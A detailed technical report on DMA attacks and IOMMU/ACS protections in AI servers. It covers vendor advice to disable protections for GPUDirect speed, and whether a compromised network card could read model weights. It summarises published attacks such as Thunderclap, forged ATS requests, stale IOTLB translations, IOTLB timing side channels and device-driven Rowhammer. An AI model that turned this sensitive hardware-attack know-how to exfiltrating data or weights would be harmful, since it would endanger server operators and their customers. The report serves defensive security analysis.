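Microsoft's *Kernel DMA Protection* describes a Windows feature that stops the Thunderspy memory attacks and turns on automatically on computers that support it. If someone plugs in an external device whose driver does not support remapping (Microsoft's term for IOMMU translation), Windows blocks the device until an authorized user signs in. The page lists the Pro, Enterprise and Education editions of Windows, but no server edition.

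For cards inside the case, DMA remapping depends largely on the driver. Microsoft's drivers for USB, SATA and NVMe storage controllers support it. Other driver makers can opt in, opt out, or opt in only when the device is external or under test, according to Microsoft's *Enabling DMA remapping for device drivers*.

Two Microsoft pages describe support for GPU remapping in Windows 11, and Microsoft requires that support to certify discrete GPUs under version 3.0 of its display driver model. Microsoft's driver guide says remapping does not support graphics drivers, but it is probably out of date. Support does not guarantee protection, because Windows can choose passthrough for a GPU that supports remapping. One main purpose of remapping is to let GPUs with a limited address range work in servers with more than a terabyte of memory.

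A remote party may be able to tell if someone has switched off IOMMU protection. Microsoft's *Kernel DMA Protection (Memory Access Protection) for OEMs* requires firmware to record the event "DMA Protection Disabled" in the computer's security chip whenever the computer starts with the IOMMU disabled or in a weaker state.

### What translation costs

One drawback of an IOMMU is the processor time it uses. The processor must create and remove a mapping for each transfer, and in strict mode it must also wait for the invalidation. When many processor cores do this at once, they may spend most of their time waiting for access to the IOMMU's command queue.

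Translations missing from the cache cause a different kind of slowdown. A device can have at most N requests in progress at once. If each request takes time T_mem without an IOMMU, and translation adds T_iommu, the device's maximum throughput is proportional to N / (T_mem + T_iommu). For example, if a request takes 700 nanoseconds and a missing translation adds 330, the maximum falls by about a third. Actual throughput falls only when this maximum drops below the speed of the link, but this can happen even if the processor has spare capacity.

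Most of the published tests use network cards, because these cards make many small transfers. *User Space Network Drivers* (2019) tested a program that controls a network card without going through the kernel. *Evaluating IOMMU-Based Shared Virtual Addressing for RISC-V Embedded Heterogeneous SoCs* (2025) tested a computing accelerator, which is more like a GPU than a network card is, on a small embedded chip. The table compares these two tests with three tests of network traffic through the Linux kernel.

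| Test | Hardware | Workload | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markuze and colleagues | Two 8-core Xeon E5-2630 v3 processors, 40 Gb/s Intel card | Receiving data on 16 cores | Strict: about a fifth of the throughput with the IOMMU off, with every core fully busy. Lazy: full throughput, with up to 20% more processor time |
| Rajapaksha and colleagues | Xeon Silver 4314, 200 Gb/s ConnectX-6 card | 16 parallel network streams | Off: 197.9 Gb/s. Lazy: 197.7 Gb/s. Strict: 140.4 Gb/s |
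| *Overcoming the IOTLB wall* | Xeon Gold 6346, 200 Gb/s ConnectX-6 card | Receiving data in 1,500-byte packets | Lazy: up to 20% less throughput than off, with the processor about 60% busy |
| *User Space Network Drivers* | Network card and Intel processor | Small packets in batches of 32 | 62% less throughput with 4 KiB pages; no loss with 2 MiB pages |
| *Evaluating IOMMU-Based Shared Virtual Addressing* | RISC-V embedded chip with an accelerator | Several small computing programs | Less than 2% of running time, when a larger cache also held the IOMMU's tables |

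Strict mode performed far worse in the 2016 test by Markuze and colleagues than in the later one by Rajapaksha and colleagues. In the 2016 test, each received packet spent around 70 microseconds waiting for the lock on the command queue. Markuze and colleagues had replaced part of Linux's mapping code with a faster version, so ordinary Linux would have performed even worse at the time. In the later test, strict mode reduced throughput by 29% compared with lazy mode.

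The two 200-gigabit tests gave different results for lazy mode, although they used the same model of network card and processors of the same generation. This is probably because they had different numbers of missing translations, which vary with packet size, the arrangement of buffers in memory, and lost packets. In *Overcoming the IOTLB wall*, using 2 MiB pages for the network buffers eliminated the performance loss, which supports this explanation.

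Creating and removing mappings should slow AI work less than it slows networking. Markuze and colleagues argue that GPU transfers use very large buffers, so the system maps and unmaps them rarely and strict mode adds little overhead. Storage falls between GPUs and networking. Their paper compares a 40-gigabit network card receiving 1.7 million packets a second with an Intel solid-state drive that completes at most 850,000 reads a second. A server that loads weights in large blocks needs far fewer mappings than either.

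Small transfers can still slow down when devices compete for the same cache. In *Beyond the Bermuda Triangle of Contention*, Costa, Martins and Pinto (2025) found that this competition made small transfers take up to 1.79 times as long on an embedded board with an Arm processor. None of these tests used an eight-GPU server or an 800-gigabit network card, so they don't show how much an IOMMU affects performance on a current AI server. An operator would have to measure that with the server's own workload.

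Some of the overhead comes from how operating systems use the hardware. Rubin, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) cite studies of working data centres in which memory protection greatly reduced throughput and made the slowest requests far slower. Their paper, *Fast & Safe IO Memory Protection*, describes a design that makes each missing translation faster to look up. They report that the design almost eliminates the overhead while keeping the strongest protection, with small changes to the operating system and none to the hardware. If that result holds on AI servers, performance will be a weak reason to choose passthrough.

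### Copying instead of remapping

Markuze and colleagues found a way to avoid most invalidations. The operating system gives each device a permanent set of buffers and lets it access only those. To send data, the system copies it into one of these buffers for the device to read. When data arrives, the device writes it into a buffer and the system copies it to its destination. Since the mappings never change, the system has no old translations to clear.

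This is also safer than strict mode. The buffers share no pages with unrelated kernel data, so the device can read only data the system meant to send to it. It also cannot alter a received packet after the system has copied and checked it. However, old data stays in the buffers until something overwrites it, so an attacker who takes over a network card's firmware may be able to read what the server sent through the card earlier. The researchers accept this weakness because they assume the device was malicious from the start.

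Copying is faster than invalidation when transfers are small. For a 1,500-byte packet, the copy took 0.11 microseconds and the invalidation it replaced took 0.61. On a single core receiving large messages, copying gave twice the throughput of strict mode and 10% more than lazy mode, but 24% less than running without an IOMMU. On 16 cores, it matched the throughput without an IOMMU, about five times that of strict mode, but used up to 60% more processor time.

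Copying loses its advantage as buffers grow. When a single core sent data in 64 KB blocks, each copy took 4.65 microseconds, about as long as remapping. Copying also pushed other data out of the processor's cache, and its throughput was 10% to 20% lower than that of the other methods. With 16 cores competing for the command queue, remapping was again slower for many buffer sizes, so the size at which it becomes faster than copying is not fixed.

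At the speed of that test, one core copies about 14 gigabytes a second and would need 71 seconds to copy a terabyte of weights. An 800-gigabit card writing into host memory at full speed would keep about seven such cores busy. Newer processors copy faster, but for large transfers the researchers recommend copying only the partly filled pages at the start and end of a buffer and mapping the full pages between them in strict mode.

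Later work tried to remove the copy. In *DAMN*, Markuze, Smolyar and colleagues (2018) had the kernel place network packets in permanently mapped memory from the start. The kernel then copies only the parts it has to process, such as packet headers. Rajapaksha and colleagues say this design has about the same throughput as lazy mode but works only for networking, not storage.

After Markettos and colleagues published *Thunderclap*, Linux developers added copying for cases where a device's data would otherwise share a page with unrelated data. Linux applies both this copying and strict mode to devices it classes as untrusted, mainly those connected through external ports such as Thunderbolt. It normally trusts a GPU, network card or drive inside a server, so those devices get only the protection of the mode the operator or distributor has chosen.

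## Are these protections switched on in servers that run AI?

These protections are often off because they slow the traffic that large models depend on. NVIDIA and AMD both tell operators to turn off ACS on most bare-metal servers, where the operating system runs directly on the hardware without virtual machines. They also usually advise putting the IOMMU in passthrough mode or turning it off on these servers. Providers that rent out virtual machines can't follow this advice, and some of NVIDIA's newer systems need different settings.

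### How GPUDirect moves data

GPUDirect is NVIDIA's name for a family of peer-to-peer transfers. One kind moves data between GPUs. GPUDirect RDMA (remote direct memory access) moves data between a GPU and a network card or another device, and GPUDirect Storage moves it between a GPU and drives or storage systems.

A GPU in one server can send results to a GPU in another without a copy being stored in either host's memory. NVIDIA's driver exposes part of the first GPU's memory through that GPU's BAR1 window, and the network card's driver gives the card the address. The card reads the results through the window and sends them over the network. A card in the second server then writes them to the second GPU's memory through that GPU's window.

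Opening a range of GPU memory can take milliseconds, much longer than a small transfer. The next transfer will probably use the same range, so NVIDIA advises software to leave it open between transfers. This also gives a malicious device more time to use the range.

Traffic between GPUs in the same server usually doesn't go over PCIe. NVIDIA's NCCL library typically uses NVLink, and AMD's Instinct accelerators use a similar link called XGMI. ACS doesn't affect either link, so in these servers the trade-off between speed and checking mainly affects traffic between GPUs and network cards or drives.

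### What the detour costs

With ACS on, a request from a network card to a GPU on the same switch has to go up to the processor and back down. Yan, in *ATS vs IOMMU-regroup*, a set of slides for the Linux Plumbers Conference, measured the effect with an NVIDIA H100 GPU and a ConnectX-7 network card:

| Machine | Setting | Speed between GPU and network card |
|---|---|---|
| Bare metal | ACS on | About 85 Gb/s |
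| Bare metal | ACS off | About 390 Gb/s |
| Virtual machine | ATS off | About 85 Gb/s |
| Virtual machine | ATS on | About 390 Gb/s |

Moving 140 gigabytes takes 2.9 seconds at 390 gigabits a second and 13 seconds at 85. Training repeats such exchanges constantly, so at the slower speed expensive GPUs would spend much of their time waiting.

The slowdown from ACS varies between servers. In a second set of results, turning ACS off raised the speed only from 85 to 120 gigabits a second. Transfers that went through the processor between devices that did not share a switch reached about 250 gigabits a second, so the worst losses seem to come from sending traffic up from a switch and back down to the same one.

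Turning ACS off made no difference in the virtual machine. The likely reason is that a switch forwards a request directly only if the address belongs to a device below it. The device addresses that a virtual machine gives its network card don't match any device below the switch, so the requests go up to the IOMMU anyway. With ATS, the card gets the physical address first, and the switch can then send the request straight to the GPU.

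### The advice for bare-metal servers

NVIDIA's troubleshooting guide for NCCL warns that the IOMMU can redirect peer-to-peer traffic to the processor, which slows that traffic or even makes it hang. The guide then says, "If PCI switches have ACS enabled, it needs to be disabled." On some servers, operators can do this by turning off the IOMMU in the firmware, but that also removes the IOMMU's protection of host memory.

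AMD's *Troubleshooting for common GPU cluster networking issues* describes ACS as a "security checkpoint" but also as a major bottleneck. It says that when performance is low, "ensuring ACS is disabled for all PCIe devices is a standard practice". AMD provides a script for this and lists ACS among the things to check when a job hangs.

The two companies differ more on the IOMMU:

- **GPUDirect RDMA.** NVIDIA's manual of May 2026 says the IOMMU must be off or in passthrough mode, because GPUDirect RDMA relies on every device using the same physical addresses.
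- **GPUDirect Storage.** NVIDIA's *Benchmarking and Configuration Guide* recommends turning off ACS for the best performance. It also recommends turning off the IOMMU on most systems, because transfers may otherwise fail or run slowly. It makes an exception for Grace Hopper, which combines NVIDIA's own processor and GPU.
- **AMD Instinct.** AMD's *Input-Output Memory Management Unit (IOMMU)* recommends passthrough mode for these accelerators and advises against turning the IOMMU off. Interrupt remapping stays on in this mode. AMD's communication library, RCCL, prints a warning if the passthrough option is missing.

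NVIDIA's storage advice has changed little since 2021, when its installation guide said that turning the IOMMU off worked best. At the time, NVIDIA supported IOMMU passthrough on some systems, including the DGX A100, but did not guarantee that transfers would work with address translation on.

However, translation and peer-to-peer transfers can sometimes work together. AMD recommends translation for Radeon GPUs that need peer-to-peer transfers, and Yan's fastest virtual machine had the IOMMU on. NVIDIA's requirement for GPUDirect RDMA therefore does not reflect a limit of all hardware, but an operator who ignores it may lose NVIDIA's support.

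### Why newer Grace systems need ACS

NVIDIA's Grace Blackwell systems pair Blackwell GPUs with NVIDIA's Grace processors. Direct transfers between a GPU and a network card typically need ATS on the processor's side, but Grace doesn't support ATS over PCIe, according to NVIDIA's *Platform Software and Configuration*. The ConnectX-8 network card avoids this limitation with a separate Data Direct function, which appears as another PCIe device on a different PCIe tree from the card's main function.

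NVIDIA's *GPUDirect RDMA Testing* requires parts of ACS to be on for these systems, even on bare metal. It tells operators to remove an older NVIDIA package that forces ACS off.

The required settings differ between the bridges, the ports that connect each device to the switch. At the GPU's bridge, operators turn on the part of ACS that sends peer-to-peer requests up to the processor, but they turn it off at the bridge for the Data Direct function. Requests from the network card can therefore still go straight to the GPU, while requests from the GPU go through the processor. This limits what a compromised GPU can do to neighbouring devices, but an attacker who controls the network card's firmware can still reach the GPU directly.

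Some Grace Hopper systems need address translation to run GPU programs. The processor and GPU use ATS over their chip-to-chip link, but Linux did not enable ATS on Arm processors in passthrough mode. NVIDIA's *Appendix D* explains that SUSE Linux Enterprise Server 15 uses passthrough by default, which stops GPU programs from running on Grace Hopper, and recommends turning it off as a workaround. Doing so also improves protection for host memory.

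### Virtual machines and cloud designs

A cloud server may run virtual machines for several customers, each with its own GPU. Customers usually control their GPU's driver and can make the GPU request any device address, so the IOMMU has to confine those requests to the customer's own memory. If ACS were off, the GPU might reach another customer's GPU through the switch.

NVIDIA's NCCL guide says, "Virtual machines require ACS to function, hence disabling ACS is not an option." For full speed, it tells operators to enable ATS in the network cards. AMD also says ACS can stay on in virtualized environments as long as ATS is on.

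Yan recommends a similar design, with ACS, the IOMMU and ATS all on. Another ACS setting lets requests marked as translated go directly between devices. This restores the speed, but the IOMMU no longer checks these requests, so separation between customers depends partly on devices marking requests correctly.

A provider that rents a whole server to one customer can also use a Linux setting that Yan describes, which turns off ACS redirection for selected devices and puts them in one IOMMU group. The group can have only one owner, so the setting doesn't expose one customer's GPU to another customer, but it leaves the owner's devices unprotected from each other.

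NVIDIA also sells software that divides one GPU into several virtual GPUs. NVIDIA's *GPUDirect RDMA and GPUDirect Storage* says network devices can access a virtual GPU's memory directly, so direct access isn't limited to bare-metal servers.

In Amazon Web Services' (AWS) Nitro design, cards that AWS controls handle networking and storage, and a small hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, gives each customer a share of them. This keeps customers from controlling the cards' firmware. Whether the IOMMU checks a card's requests to a GPU still depends on how AWS sets ACS and ATS in each type of GPU server. AWS also rents bare-metal servers, where customers choose their own operating system and its IOMMU mode.

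### Can a network card read the weights without the IOMMU seeing it?

Yes, if ACS is off and several other conditions hold. This conclusion is based on vendors' descriptions of their hardware, not on a demonstrated attack on an AI server.

1. **A direct route.** The card and the GPU share a PCIe switch, or several linked switches, and no port on the way sends the card's request up to the processor. AI servers are often built this way.
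2. **An open range.** The data must be in a part of GPU memory that the BAR1 window currently shows. The window may be large enough for everything. A sample report in NVIDIA's 2021 guide lists an A100 with 40 gigabytes of memory and a 64-gigabyte window. But what a device can read depends on which ranges the driver has opened.
3. **The address.** The card needs to know where the window is. It receives suitable addresses for its normal transfers and could try others near them.
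4. **A way out.** A network card can send the data over its own connection. A drive can store it, but the attacker then needs another way to collect it.

The weights may not be in an open range. GPUs mainly open the buffers they use for communication, which may hold only intermediate results. Some training methods also pass parts of the weights between GPUs through these buffers. When GPUDirect Storage loads a model, it may write the weights straight to their final location, which must be open during the write and may stay open afterward. It may instead write them piece by piece into a temporary buffer, from which the GPU copies them.

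If a subverted network card carries the weights into the server, it can copy them as they pass unless they are encrypted. It doesn't need a forged request to do this, and no IOMMU setting prevents it. Having ACS off matters most for attacks by devices that were not supposed to handle the weights, and for attacks that read or change GPU memory later.

Turning on the IOMMU alone does not block the direct route. A malicious card can send a request to the physical address of the GPU's window instead of using its assigned device address. The switch recognizes the physical address and forwards the request without passing it through the IOMMU. The table shows what a malicious card can reach in each combination, assuming the card shares a switch with the GPU.

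| ACS | IOMMU | Host memory | Open ranges of GPU memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off or passthrough | All of it | Yes |
| Off | Translating | Only pages mapped for the card | Yes |
| On | Off or passthrough | All of it | Yes, if the processor forwards peer-to-peer reads |
| On | Translating, without ATS | Only pages mapped for the card | Only ranges mapped for the card |
| On, but translated requests can go directly | Translating, with ATS | Depends on whether the card can falsely mark requests as translated | The same |

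The third row depends on the processor. According to AMD, its processors before the Zen generation supported only peer-to-peer writes, while Zen and later ones also support reads. On the older processors, a card could alter the weights but not copy them this way.

A server that follows the bare-metal advice matches the first row. Its operator could protect most of host memory by switching to the settings in the second row, if the GPU software works with translation on. Protecting GPU memory from neighbouring devices also requires ACS.

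### Is the IOMMU off by default?

The blog post *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (Schneier on Security, 2026) describes attacks that GPU programs can carry out only when the IOMMU is off, "as is the default in BIOS settings". (BIOS is an older name for start-up firmware.) Whether the IOMMU is off on a given server depends on three separate choices.

**The firmware setting** controls whether the operating system can use the IOMMU, and the default varies. In the NVIDIA forum thread *Isaac Sim issue with IOMMU on bare metal*, a user found the IOMMU active on an AMD computer whose firmware setting was "auto". In *GPUDirect RDMA Bandwidth Bottleneck (~38Gbps) on ASUS WS X299 SAGE/10G*, another user found that ACS was on by default on an ASUS workstation board, which limited direct transfers to about 38 gigabits a second until the user turned it off. These two forum posts show that some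 boards have protection on, but not how most servers arrive from the factory.

**The kernel default** determines how Linux uses an available IOMMU. AMD says Linux enables the IOMMU in translating mode by default. Intel's version may need a start-up option. Whoever builds the kernel can also choose passthrough, as SUSE did.

The vendor's recommendation often matters most on AI servers, because their operators tune them for speed. An AMD server that would have started with translation on may run in passthrough because its operator followed AMD's guide for Instinct accelerators.

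The blog's claim is therefore wrong as a general rule, but a bare-metal AI server in passthrough mode is as exposed as the claim implies.

### What is not public

Vendor guides show what operators are told to do, but not whether they do it. The companies that run the largest AI clusters generally don't publish their ACS settings, IOMMU modes or PCIe switch configurations, so the share of these servers with the direct route open is unknown. It is also unknown how much GPU memory their software leaves open between transfers, or whether large operators have arranged with vendors to use stricter settings than the public guides recommend.

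Protection may differ even among one operator's servers. AMD warns that a firmware option to disable Access Control Services (ACS) often covers only some devices. NVIDIA says operators have to turn ACS off again after every restart on certain Broadcom switches, so a server may be better protected after a restart until a script disables ACS.

Operators can check their own machines with tools meant for fixing performance problems. Linux can list the ACS settings of each PCIe bridge, and the kernel's boot options show whether passthrough is selected. NVIDIA's GPUDirect Storage checker reports whether ACS is on at any switch and whether the IOMMU is disabled. Another NVIDIA tool shows how much of each GPU's BAR1 window is in use, a rough guide to how much memory other devices could reach. A customer who rents a virtual machine usually can't see the physical switches and has to ask the provider.

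## How can a device get round an IOMMU that is switched on?

A malicious device can exploit several weaknesses in how IOMMUs and operating systems work together. It can falsely mark its requests as already translated, read other data on a memory page it is allowed to use, keep access it should have lost, or feed bad values to its driver. It can also spy on its neighbours, or change bits in their memory, without making a forbidden request. Developers have blocked several of these attacks for devices on external ports such as Thunderbolt, but most of the fixes do not cover cards inside a server.

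### A device that works as a real network card

Most earlier attack boards sent requests to memory without acting as a working device. An IOMMU stops these boards easily, because the operating system has not mapped any memory for them. Markettos and colleagues therefore built Thunderclap, a programmable device that imitates a working network card. It combines an FPGA with an Arm processor, which runs a software model of Intel's 82574L network card. The model comes from QEMU, a free program that emulates whole computers.

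Every operating system the researchers tested has a driver for this card. The system loaded the driver, gave the card access to memory and exchanged ordinary network traffic with it. Meanwhile, extra code on the device sent malicious requests. Where the IOMMU was off by default, they turned it on if the system could use it.

| Operating system | How it used the IOMMU | What the device obtained |
|---|---|---|
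| Windows 7, 8.1, and 10 Home and Pro | Not at all | All of memory, to read and write |
| Windows 10 Enterprise | Only with an optional security feature; all devices shared one set of mappings | Almost all of memory, though the feature may protect a small secure area |
| macOS 10.10 to 10.13 | On by default; all devices shared one set of mappings | Decrypted traffic from a private network connection; a command line with administrator rights |
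| FreeBSD 11 and TrueOS 10.3 | Off by default; separate mappings for each device | The ability to make the kernel run a function of the attacker's choice, shown on TrueOS |
| Linux (Ubuntu 16.04, Fedora 25, Red Hat Enterprise Linux 7.1) | Off by default; separate mappings for each device | Kernel data and decrypted network traffic; all of memory through ATS |

The researchers began telling vendors about the flaws in 2016. Apple fixed the attack that gained administrator access in macOS 10.12.4, although a device could still crash the kernel. Microsoft announced Kernel DMA Protection in 2018, at first only for Thunderbolt devices on computers that shipped with Windows 10 version 1803. Intel changed Linux to turn on the IOMMU and disable ATS for Thunderbolt ports. The FreeBSD Project replied that its security team did not currently cover malicious devices, but asked for a copy of the paper.

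In *Exploitation from malicious PCI Express peripherals*, a doctoral thesis from the same project, Rothwell (2019) estimates that the parts for a small, disguised attack device would cost about $150.

### False information in PCIe requests

When a device uses ATS to mark a request as already translated, the request contains no proof that the IOMMU ever supplied the address.

Markettos and colleagues had their device list ATS as a feature, and Linux turned ATS on. The device had no access to memory at first, but once it marked its requests as already translated, it could reach all of memory. Rothwell explains that for this attack, the device only had to imitate a network card well enough for Linux to accept it as working. Two of the test machines, a server and a Dell laptop, supported ATS. FreeBSD and macOS did not support it, and the researchers suspected that Windows did not either.

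AMD's hardware has a similar gap. According to *IOMMU Support for Virtual-Address Remote DMA in an ARMv8 environment* (2025), AMD's IOMMU only checks that the device has permission to send translated addresses. A device with that permission can therefore reach any physical address if it can freely mark its requests as translated. Someone who builds a device can give it this ability. Whether a genuine network card with altered firmware has it depends on how much of each request the firmware controls, which these studies did not test.

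ACS can block requests marked as translated, but this setting was off by default on the machines that Markettos and colleagues tested. Blocking these requests also loses the speed that virtual machines gain from ATS. Tiemann and colleagues advise allowing ATS only for trusted devices, but the safety of host memory then depends on the security of those devices' firmware.

A device can also send a false identifying number, which the IOMMU uses to choose a table of mappings. Rothwell explains that a device gets its number from the configuration requests it receives, so a malicious device can send a different one. Markettos and colleagues describe a 2010 experiment by Lone Sang and others, in which a device used a network card's number to write false packets into host memory. This method is less useful for reading memory than for writing to it, because PCIe sends the reply to the device whose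 number is in the request.

Lone Sang's group later built a device that recorded and sent keystrokes. It used an older type of peer-to-peer request that does not address memory, so the IOMMU did not check these requests.

### Other data on a permitted page

An IOMMU grants access to whole pages of memory, so a device can reach other data on the same page as its buffer. On macOS and FreeBSD, this data included a short description at the start of each network buffer, which could hold the address of a function for the kernel to call when it had finished with the buffer.

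Thunderclap replaced the address of the function that the kernel calls after a packet is sent, then reported that it had sent the packet. The kernel then called the function that the attacker had chosen. macOS loads its kernel at a random location to make such attacks harder, but its USB and disk drivers had left a kernel address on pages that every device could read. The device used that address to work out where the kernel was.

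macOS gave all devices the same mappings, so a simpler board that did not imitate a network card could carry out the same attack. Separate mappings did not protect FreeBSD, because the card's own buffers held the function address.

Linux keeps these function addresses on a different page from the packet data, but it took memory for packets from a general pool. A 2 KiB buffer fills half a page, and another part of the kernel may use the other half. On Fedora, the researchers examined the pages that a genuine Intel network card could access and found a table of functions that rewrite network addresses. A malicious card could change this table to send traffic to the attacker's server, though the researchers did not report doing so.

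Linux now protects against this by copying data for devices it does not trust. Rajapaksha and colleagues found that, on Linux 6.4, some data still leaked through shared pages in strict mode until they added copying. On their 200-gigabit network, adding copying to strict mode reduced throughput from 71% to 67% of lazy mode's.

The overhead was small for networking but may be higher for GPUs. When Markettos and colleagues recorded which host memory each device used, the network card reused a fairly small area, while the GPU used many small blocks scattered across memory with unused gaps between them. Giving each block its own page would require many more mappings and put more pressure on the IOTLB.

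### Access that lasts too long

In 2024, Rajapaksha and colleagues at Boston University showed how a network card could use lazy mode's delay in clearing old translations to read data from a drive. They believe this was the first published demonstration of such an attack:

1. The network card's driver maps a page that holds an outgoing packet. The card reads the packet, and the IOMMU stores the translation.
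2. The driver removes the mapping and frees the page, but the stored translation remains.
3. Linux gives the same physical page to the drive, which writes data there.
4. The card reads from its old device address and receives the drive's data.

The researchers filled the drive with a recognizable value, which the malicious card repeatedly obtained. Some leaks came from shared pages and others from old address translations. On an AI server, the drive's data could include model weights on their way to host memory.

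The researchers ran the attack only on a computer emulated by QEMU. The emulated IOTLB holds 1,024 translations, while a real one may hold as few as 32, so an old translation might disappear sooner on real hardware. They argue that a device could prevent this by using the translation regularly. The same delay could let a card alter a packet after the firewall has approved it.

Strict mode prevents this, but Rajapaksha and colleagues propose a fix with less overhead that adds one bit to each IOTLB entry. When the operating system removes a mapping, it signals the IOMMU, which changes the bit and rejects any further use of that entry. Linux can still clear the old entries later in batches.

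| Method, on the emulated computer | Network throughput |
|---|---|
| IOMMU off | 5.52 Gb/s |
| Lazy mode | 4.73 Gb/s |
| Proposed fix | 3.95 Gb/s |
| Proposed fix with copying | 3.82 Gb/s |
| Strict mode | 3.51 Gb/s |
| Strict mode with copying | 3.47 Gb/s |

The proposed fix was 12.7% faster than strict mode but 16% slower than lazy mode. It also requires changing the IOMMU hardware, so operators cannot add it to existing servers.

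A malicious device can also keep access longer by never reporting that it has finished. Linux leaves a page mapped until the network card reports that it has sent the packet. Markettos and colleagues had their device withhold these reports while the kernel reused other parts of the pages. The device read decrypted network traffic, data that revealed the kernel's randomized location in memory, and messages between local programs, sent over a channel that some software uses to handle login keys. Strict mode does not prevent this, because the kernel has not yet tried to remove the mapping. Copying helps, because the device's pages then hold no unrelated data.

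### Drivers that accept whatever a device writes

Even a well-confined device has to share some memory with its driver. A network card and its driver, for example, share a list that gives the address and length of each buffer. Drives and USB controllers use similar lists. If a device writes a false length and the driver uses it without checking, the driver may write past the end of a buffer. The IOMMU cannot stop this, because the processor makes the write.

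*GPUBreach* reports a recent case in which a GPU changed a value in memory it was allowed to use, and NVIDIA's driver then wrote outside a buffer. Markettos and colleagues describe a 2017 case in which the security researcher Gal Beniamini took over an Apple device's Wi-Fi chip by radio. A flaw in how the operating system handled a shared list let Beniamini change the IOMMU's mappings, so the IOMMU no longer confined the chip.

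An attacker can also look for the weakest driver available and build a device to target it, because the operating system selects a driver based on the identity the device reports. On a Mac, Thunderclap posed as a network card from Apple's first Mac Pro because macOS accepted only approved Thunderbolt devices.

A driver can protect itself by copying every value it receives from a device and then checking the copy, which the device cannot change. However, there are thousands of drivers, and many of their developers assumed that they could trust the hardware. In 2019, Markettos and colleagues noted that Microsoft's documentation did not yet explain how to write a driver that could withstand a malicious device. Apple's fix scrambled the function addresses that devices could see, but left other data exposed that might allow new attacks.

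### Spying through the shared cache

When one device uses new address translations, they may push another device's translations out of the shared IOTLB, which slows the second device's next requests. A device can therefore tell when a neighbour was active by timing its own requests. The IOMMU doesn't block this because the device never reads the neighbour's memory.

Kim, Park and colleagues studied the IOTLB, the IOMMU's cache of address translations, on an Intel Xeon Silver 4316 in *DEVIOUS* (2023). The IOTLB has 256 entries for 4 KiB pages, arranged in 32 groups of eight, and another 128 for 2 MiB pages. The attacker fills a group with translations, waits, and then uses them again. A delay shows that another device has used the same group.

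The researchers tested four attacks. Two used a GPU to cross the boundary between virtual machines. The other two used a network card with remote direct memory access (RDMA), which let an attacker on another computer time the victim's IOTLB.

| What the attacker wanted | Setup | Result |
|---|---|---|
| To pass secret messages between two virtual machines | A GPU in each machine | 2.5 kilobits a second with 2.2% errors, using one group; 41 kilobits a second with 16 groups |
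| To learn when someone was typing | An NVIDIA A100 GPU in one machine, and a network card receiving remote login traffic in the other | Packet arrival times correct to within 0.81 milliseconds on average |
| To learn whether someone had requested a particular item from a data store | An RDMA network card | 89.5% accuracy, rising to 99.2% with 20 observations |
| To identify the website open in a Chrome browser | An RDMA network card, and a browser using a GPU | 98.9% accuracy among 100 sites; 86.8% among 300 |

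The typing attack reveals the time between keystrokes, not the letters. The measurements were precise enough to help an attacker guess what someone typed, because people leave about 240 milliseconds between keys on average. In the website test, the victim visited only sites that the attacker had already recorded. The attacker would need to retrain the classifier for a different GPU or browser version, and activity from other devices would make the classifier less accurate.

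Tiemann and colleagues learned much less when they used an FPGA to watch an NVIDIA T4 GPU running a database. They compared queries that returned no rows, one row and 409,600 rows. Larger results took longer, but the traces were otherwise similar, and the attacker could tell little more than whether the GPU was in use. The GPU loaded its data in large blocks, so the pattern of its requests did not depend on the contents of the data. The processor then collected the results without using the IOTLB.

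Neither study tested an AI model. If a model's weights stayed in GPU memory, an attacker would probably learn mainly when the model was busy, much as with the database. If the operator moved the model's cached attention data to host memory, the attacker might learn more from the extra transfers. Tiemann and colleagues expected faster links such as PCIe 5.0 to encourage smaller and more frequent transfers, which would make the leaks more detailed.

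Strict mode and copying do not prevent these leaks between customers. A provider can prevent them by never letting different customers' devices share an IOMMU. In an example from Tiemann and colleagues, a server with eight GPU slots and four IOMMUs could then serve only four customers with one GPU each. ATS keeps a device's activity out of the shared cache but brings back the danger of falsely marked requests.

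Kim and colleagues also built a detector that uses the activity counters in Intel's newer Xeon processors, and measured an overhead of less than 5%. Hardware that divides the cache between customers would be a stronger defence. The researchers found an Intel patent for one way to do this, but no sign that anyone was building it. Competition for the IOTLB was still a research problem in 2025, when Costa and colleagues called for more work on it.

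### Changing bits through permitted reads

A Rowhammer attack changes bits in memory by repeatedly activating neighbouring rows of memory cells. The IOMMU controls which addresses a device can use, but it cannot stop electrical interference between rows. A device that reads only memory it is allowed to use might therefore change data belonging to the kernel or another program.

Dumitru and colleagues demonstrated this effect in 2025 and named it Thunderhammer. They first used a commercial ZDMA attack board on two computers with DDR3, an older type of memory. Repeated reads changed bits on one computer through a PCIe slot and on the other through a Thunderbolt port.

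The newer DDR4 memory was harder to attack. Its chips look for heavily used rows and refresh the rows next to them. The processor's memory controller also reorders requests to activate fewer rows. The standard board changed no bits, so the researchers reprogrammed it to time its requests precisely. With the best settings, the board could generally reproduce all the bit changes they had already found by running software on the target computer. Through Thunderbolt, it reproduced about 80% of them.

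The board also reproduced about 80% with the IOMMU switched on, but the researchers helped it by writing a driver for the target computer that assigned the board memory they already knew would cause changes. A real attacker would have to get suitable memory from an ordinary driver, and valuable data would have to be in the right place next to it. The results show that device traffic can cause damage across the IOMMU's boundary, but the researchers did not take over the computer or change a chosen piece of data.

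The evidence is weaker still for AI servers, because all three targets had Intel Core processors made for personal computers. Intel's server processors can serve a device's reads from their cache, so repeated reads may never reach the memory chips. The researchers think an attacker could get round this by forcing the data out of the cache, but they did not test this. They also did not test the newer DDR5 memory, which refreshes its cells every 32 milliseconds instead of every 64.

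Servers also commonly use error-correcting code (ECC) memory, which stores extra bits to detect and repair a limited number of changed bits. ECC should greatly reduce the number of successful changes, but earlier researchers have defeated it. Dumitru and colleagues suggest that PCIe switches or processors could also limit how many requests a device sends. The device could still keep its full data rate by sending fewer, larger requests.

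### What still works on a current server?

Most of these attacks depend on whether Linux treats the device as trusted, which it normally does for a card in an internal slot. An attacker who installs a malicious card or takes over a genuine card's firmware benefits from that trust.

| Weakness | Untrusted external device | Card inside a server |
|---|---|---|
| False ATS marks | Blocked, because Linux disables ATS | Open if ATS is on and the attacker can control the mark |
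| Other data on a permitted page | Blocked by copying | Open by default, even in strict mode |
| Old translations | Blocked by strict mode | Open in lazy mode, the usual default on Intel and AMD processors |
| Pages that the device keeps open | Limited by copying | Open by default |
| Driver flaws | Fixed one at a time | Fixed one at a time |
| Timing the IOTLB | Possible if the device shares an IOMMU with the victim | Possible if the device shares an IOMMU with the victim |
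| Rowhammer through device reads | Shown on personal computers | Not tested on servers |

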